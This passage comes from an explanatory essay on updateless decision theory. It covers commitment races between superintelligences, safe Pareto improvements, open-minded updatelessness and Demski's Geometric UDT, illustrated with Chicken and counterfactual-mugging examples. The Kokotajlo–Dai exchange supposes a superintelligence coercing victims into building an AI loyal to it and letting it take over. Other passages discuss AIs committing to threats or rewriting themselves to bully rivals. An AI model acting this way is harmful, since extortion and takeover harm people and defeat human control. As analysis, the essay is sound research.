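On the other hand, updateful agents might lose most of their resources to bullies. Soto doesn't know which effect would be stronger, and thinks it might depend on the setting: the training of a single AI, competition on Earth, or encounters between galaxies. The payoffs in Chicken suggest that neither type has to win. Daring does better than swerving when fewer than one driver in twelve dares, and worse when more do. If drivers multiplied according to their payoffs, the population would settle at that share, and some drivers would still crash.

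Soto's conclusion covers several hopes. One is that most superintelligences will converge on the same clearly specified level of updatelessness, and that this level will be high. Another is that they can all reason from roughly the same state of ignorance when they trade acausally. A third is that when they meet, they will easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no party could do better without another doing worse. Soto says this certainly doesn't look more than 80% likely, and personally puts it below 50%. These figures are judgements, not calculations, and Soto doesn't say whether they apply to each hope or to all of them together.

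In the comments, Soto counted the "logical handshake" among the most likely of the hopes. In a logical handshake, each agent does its part of a joint plan once it is confident enough that the others will do theirs. But to become confident, the agents have to think about each other, and they will do that only if they expect it to be safe.

Kokotajlo was more hopeful, arguing that even AIs only as good as humans at this sort of thing would most likely squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually agree on norms and form a stable society. He gave the example of kidnapping, which is rare because governments suppress it, even though most people would pay a ransom for someone they loved. Dai replied that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, while a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo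 agreed that the difference was important, and still counted commitment races among the most important problems to work on.

### Partial remedies

Soto suggests that if a young AI seemed about to make a naive commitment, people could first teach it things they are already fairly sure are safe to know. His example is safe Pareto improvements, arrangements that leave no party worse off than it would have been without them, however the bargaining goes. Suppose two drivers agree in advance to replace any crash with a mock crash in which each loses 1 instead of 10. If they dare exactly as often as before, the agreement can't leave either worse off. But they also have to commit to daring only that often, because a milder crash makes daring more attractive. With the old payoffs, committing was better than waiting only if the other driver's chance of giving way was above about 0.85. With a mock crash,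 that threshold falls to 0.5.

DiGiovanni thinks the most promising approach is to get arrangements of this kind in place early and leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs. But the parties still have to agree on an arrangement. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a mock fight is only one of the deals that are better for both sides than a real fight. If a real fight does enough damage, you can truthfully tell your opponent that a deal giving you almost everything would be better for both of you than fighting. This restarts the race to commit, because each side has a reason to commit to its favourite deal before the other does.

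Another remedy is to delay when commitments become binding. Under a protocol called Boomerang, commitments are tentative at first, which gives the parties time to study the situation and check for clashes. They don't need to anticipate everything the others might do, because they can examine each commitment after someone makes it. This should be especially useful when many parties commit at once. The delay can also help when there is no clash, because a hurried solution may be poor, and the parties can use the time to bargain for one that is better for everyone.

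With such a delay, the two drivers who each thought the other had a 0.9 chance of giving way would learn in time that they were both wrong. But the delay alone doesn't settle which of them should back down, and it requires a shared mechanism for making commitments, which the parties to an acausal trade don't have.

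## Can an updateless agent get a better prior?

The drivers in Soto's argument crash because each sticks to a poor prior. Several researchers have asked whether an agent could replace its prior as it comes to understand its situation and still keep the benefits of being updateless.

### Possibilities the agent never thought of

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author consider agents whose priors leave something out entirely. Someone playing a board game, for example, may discover a crucial rule halfway through. Philosophers call this kind of discovery "awareness growth". Ordinary updating can't deal with it, because if you are certain that either X or Y is true and then think of Z, updating on evidence leaves Z at probability zero. You need a new prior that covers all three.

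Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor moves first, but it can foresee how Alice will respond to each move. If her policy is to dare even after the predictor has dared, an ordinary predictor swerves and Alice gets 3. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets 1. There are also "crazy" predictors, which dare whatever Alice's policy is. If the chance of meeting one is c, then with the payoffs given earlier a policy of daring is worth

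3(1 − c) − 10c = 3 − 13c,

and a policy of swerving is worth 1. Daring is better when c is below 2/13, or about 15%.

Suppose crazy predictors have never occurred to Alice. She settles on daring, sees the predictor dare, and only then thinks of them. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the discovery and dares anyway. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have started with if she had known about crazy predictors, and follows the best policy under that prior. If that prior makes both kinds of predictor equally likely, daring is worth −3.5, so she swerves. She is still updateless, because she doesn't raise c after seeing the predictor dare.

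An ordinary predictor can exploit this. It foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it dares and gets 3. Alice gets 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 3. Macé and colleagues also describe a more guarded agent, which revises its policy except when that would let someone exploit it. In this game the guarded agent keeps daring, although daring is worth −3.5 by its own revised prior. They show that no version can always avoid both being exploited and choosing badly by its own revised prior, and they prefer the exploitable one. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors all along would also have swerved, and ordinary predictors would have exploited her in the same way.

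Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this brings back the commitment race. If agents revise their priors when someone surprises them, each has a reason to commit to a threat the others haven't imagined. Kokotajlo granted that a prior is probably harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs, since behaviour the agent has already thought of doesn't change its prior. But he doubted that this solved the whole problem. One of the authors replied that others can gain only by making an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know at the start.

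How much a rival can gain depends on the revised prior. If Alice decides that she should have given c a probability of 5%, daring is worth 2.35 and she keeps daring, so an ordinary predictor gains nothing by surprising her. It can exploit her only if she gives the new possibility a probability above 2/13. Macé and colleagues don't offer a rule for setting this number. One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed but doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility. Critics add that it can't hold in general, because discovering Z may be evidence about whether X is more likely than Y. Another commenter suggested that Alice should reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". The reply was that this would prevent some bad commitments but wouldn't settle what she should do once she had thought of it.

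Soto's post says that open-minded updatelessness leaves the basic trade-off in place. In Soto's view, it is a search for partial commitments that seem safe given our current knowledge of game theory, and that knowledge is just another prior. A commenter replied that if an agent knows of a specific reason why staying open-minded might hurt it, and gives that reason enough weight, open-minded updatelessness will itself recommend fixing the policy. If the agent knows of no such reason, the commenter argued, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness does harm. This is a good defence of open-mindedness as a standard for one agent, but two drivers playing Chicken can both revise their priors carefully and still crash.

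### Learning from a broad prior

A prior that leaves nothing out causes a different problem, which Demski described in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). To learn what world it is in, an agent has to start with a broad prior that gives some probability to many strange worlds. An updateless agent keeps weighing those worlds after it learns that it doesn't live in them.

Demski's first example is a counterfactual mugging that never ends. You lose the toss and pay $100, and the predictor comes back every week to ask for another $100 for the same toss. If you had won, it would have given you $10,000 for every week you would have paid after losing. Under your prior, each payment is worth $4,950 on average, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. Demski expected readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week. Several commenters, including Wei Dai, didn't, and Demski accepted that the example only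 worked on people who already agreed.

The second example is more persuasive. In Lizard World, lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully everywhere. With Soto's stakes, a policy of paying in the counterfactual mugging is worth $450 on Earth. If an updateless agent's prior gives even odds to Earth and Lizard World, it will refuse to pay whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $450, even after seeing that it is on Earth. If its prior gives Lizard World one chance in a million, the reward must be worth more than about $450 million for the agent to refuse. One commenter pointed out that other imaginary worlds might punish what the lizards reward. Demski conceded some overstatement, but thought it unlikely that all the rewards and punishments would cancel out.

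Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might also start out fairly sure that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. He thought that a reasonable prior would solve both problems, and that philosophy has to work out what a reasonable prior contains. Demski answered that the problem is worse for UDT. An updateful agent can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, and its designers can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. Neither helps a UDT agent, which keeps using the probability it began with. Dai's comparison holds for hypotheses that evidence can do little to test, such as a god who acts only after death, but a UDT agent also keeps giving weight to hypotheses that evidence has already refuted.

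In 2023, Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track, and thought its main achievement was showing that decision theory is more puzzling than people had realised.

Demski's essay considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which an agent is updateless about recent information but eventually updates on every fact. One example is an agent that always acts on what it knew a year ago. In the endless mugging, it pays for a year and then stops. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, the agent would keep paying, because the latest result would always be too recent to count. It would also stop taking the lizards into account a year after learning that it was on Earth. However, it loses some of the strategic benefit of updatelessness, since a bully who can keep up a threat for more than a year may get its way. Demski did not endorse the condition as a requirement of rationality,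 and left open whether any prior would allow a UDT agent to satisfy it, adding that Diffractor seemed to have made some progress on the question.

A commenter who approaches the subject through learning theory thought that an agent can't stay perfectly updateless and also learn, just as it can't avoid every irreversible mistake and also discover every opportunity. This commenter would be updateless about the physical world but learn freely about logic. That is close to the rule of updating only on calculations, and it has the same weakness against bullies.

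### Whether updateless agents would rewrite themselves

The usual objection to any such compromise is that the agent would still want to rewrite itself. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that UDT agents were any more stable. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues proved theorems showing that they were, assuming that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour.

One of the theorems covers a UDT 1.0 agent that knows it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but not what it will do. This case is closer to trusting a later self, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future response. The agent also has to know how valuable its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

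Demski and colleagues do not apply these theorems to commitment races, where the assumption about outward behaviour probably fails. Suppose the other driver can read a short program but can't follow a long chain of reasoning. It swerves for a driver whose program is just the instruction to dare. It can't predict a driver who would reach the same decision after an hour's thought, so it dares. The two drivers behave identically, but the simple one gets 3 and the thoughtful one gets −10, so the thoughtful one would gain by rewriting itself as the simple one. Macé and colleagues list this among the reasons an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded, because rivals may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

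The theorems also don't make the prior any better. To show how an updateless agent should handle improved information, Demski and colleagues use a mugging with a biased coin. All degrees of bias are equally likely, the stakes are $10 and $100, and the predictor lets you watch some practice tosses first. If p is now your probability of losing, paying is worth

100(1 − p) − 10p = 100 − 110p,

so you should pay when p is below 10/11. After ten practice tosses that all go the losing way, p is 11/12 and you should refuse. This assumes that the predictor, when it works out what you would have done, imagines you seeing the same practice tosses. If it averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and always pay, because the coin is fair on average.

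Ideally an agent would treat its own calculations in the same way, and act on them wherever the predictor takes them into account. Nobody knows how to do this. A logical inductor that has barely started running still makes judgements that the paper calls "basically arbitrary". It is also unclear what would correspond to the practice tosses when an agent learns by thinking, because its whole state of belief changes. Sam Eisenstat has found a way to treat those changes as observations, but the agent would still need sensible beliefs about what follows from its own policy, and the paper offers only conjectures about how it could get them.

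### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor both suggested to Demski that the hypotheses in a prior might bargain with one another, instead of each counting in proportion to its probability. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives a small example. You have $500, and the predictor will ask for $100 five times on the same toss, with $10,000 at stake each time. An ordinary updateless agent pays all five times. Suppose you instead maximise the product of what you end up with in the two branches:

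| Times you pay | Winning branch | Losing branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The calculation has you pay twice, but it wrongly assumes that both branches would be left with nothing if they failed to agree. The losing branch could refuse and keep its $500. Demski acknowledged that the losing branch gains nothing from the mugging and would have to agree to it as part of a larger deal. A commenter objected that this only divides the offers into some where you are updateless and some where you aren't, so the trade-off is just as sharp in each offer. Demski was content to get part of the benefit of being updateless and part of the benefit of updating.

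The full proposal came in November 2025, in *Geometric UDT*. Demski imagines people building a superintelligence before they know whether what they really value is rainbows or puppies. The odds are even, and the AI will be able to tell within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are what people value, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Anything else is worth nothing. The two columns below give the expected value of each policy, first if each hypothesis cares only about the world in which it is true, and then if each cares equally about both worlds:

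| Policy | Cares about one world | Cares about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case, a UDT agent learns what people value and makes it. In the second, it makes rainbows whatever it learns, because rainbows are worth slightly more. If people actually value puppies, the result is a catastrophe. Diffractor discovered hypotheses of the second kind and named them "nosy neighbors". They are hard to rule out. For instance, someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and a person who loves puppies might care about the simulated puppies. Demski thinks human values may well be nosy in this way.

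Geometric UDT applies the Nash bargaining solution to the hypotheses. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updateful agent would do. For each hypothesis h, let G(h, π) be the utility it expects from policy π minus the utility it expects from this fallback. The agent then chooses

the policy π that maximises the product of G(h, π) over all the hypotheses,

among policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than the fallback. (The restriction matters, since two losses multiply to a positive number, as a commenter noticed.) In the nosy case, the fallback gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would change these to 200 and 0, so the puppy hypothesis refuses. No other policy helps one without hurting the other, and the agent makes what people value. If each world could produce twice as much of what the other hypothesis wants, the two would trade.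 The agent would put puppies in the rainbow world and rainbows in the puppy world, giving the hypotheses 200 and 180.

The result is still updateless, but with a different prior. If an agent gave rainbows a probability of 9/19 instead of 1/2, it would value making what people value and always making rainbows equally, at about 94.7 each. Demski calls such a prior "fair", in contrast to the "honest" prior that records what the agent believes.

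One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the nosy case, because under either hypothesis it doesn't matter which world people are in, so they have no reason to find out. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds fully described what people want. But if people have true values that they don't yet know, Demski argued, Geometric UDT does better by those values, whatever they are. That is true only compared with the updateful fallback, which Geometric UDT can never do worse than. Compared with ordinary UDT, it is a kind of insurance that leaves people with 100 instead of 200 if rainbows turn out to be right.

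The method fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Any change that benefits one harms the other, so if neither is to lose, both must gain zero. This makes the whole product zero, so the agent is indifferent even to changes that would benefit every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, no change can benefit some without harming others. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values.

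This bargaining takes place inside one agent, so it doesn't give two rivals a shared prior or a way to reach agreement. In Chicken, it can even make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose Alice treats the ordinary and the crazy predictor as two hypotheses. Her updateful fallback is to swerve when the predictor dares, which gives her 1 under either hypothesis. A policy of daring would give her 3 if the predictor is ordinary but −10 if it is crazy. The bargain rules out daring because it would leave her worse off than the fallback if the predictor is crazy. Alice therefore swerves even if she thinks only one predictor in a million is crazy, and every ordinary predictor that knows this will dare.
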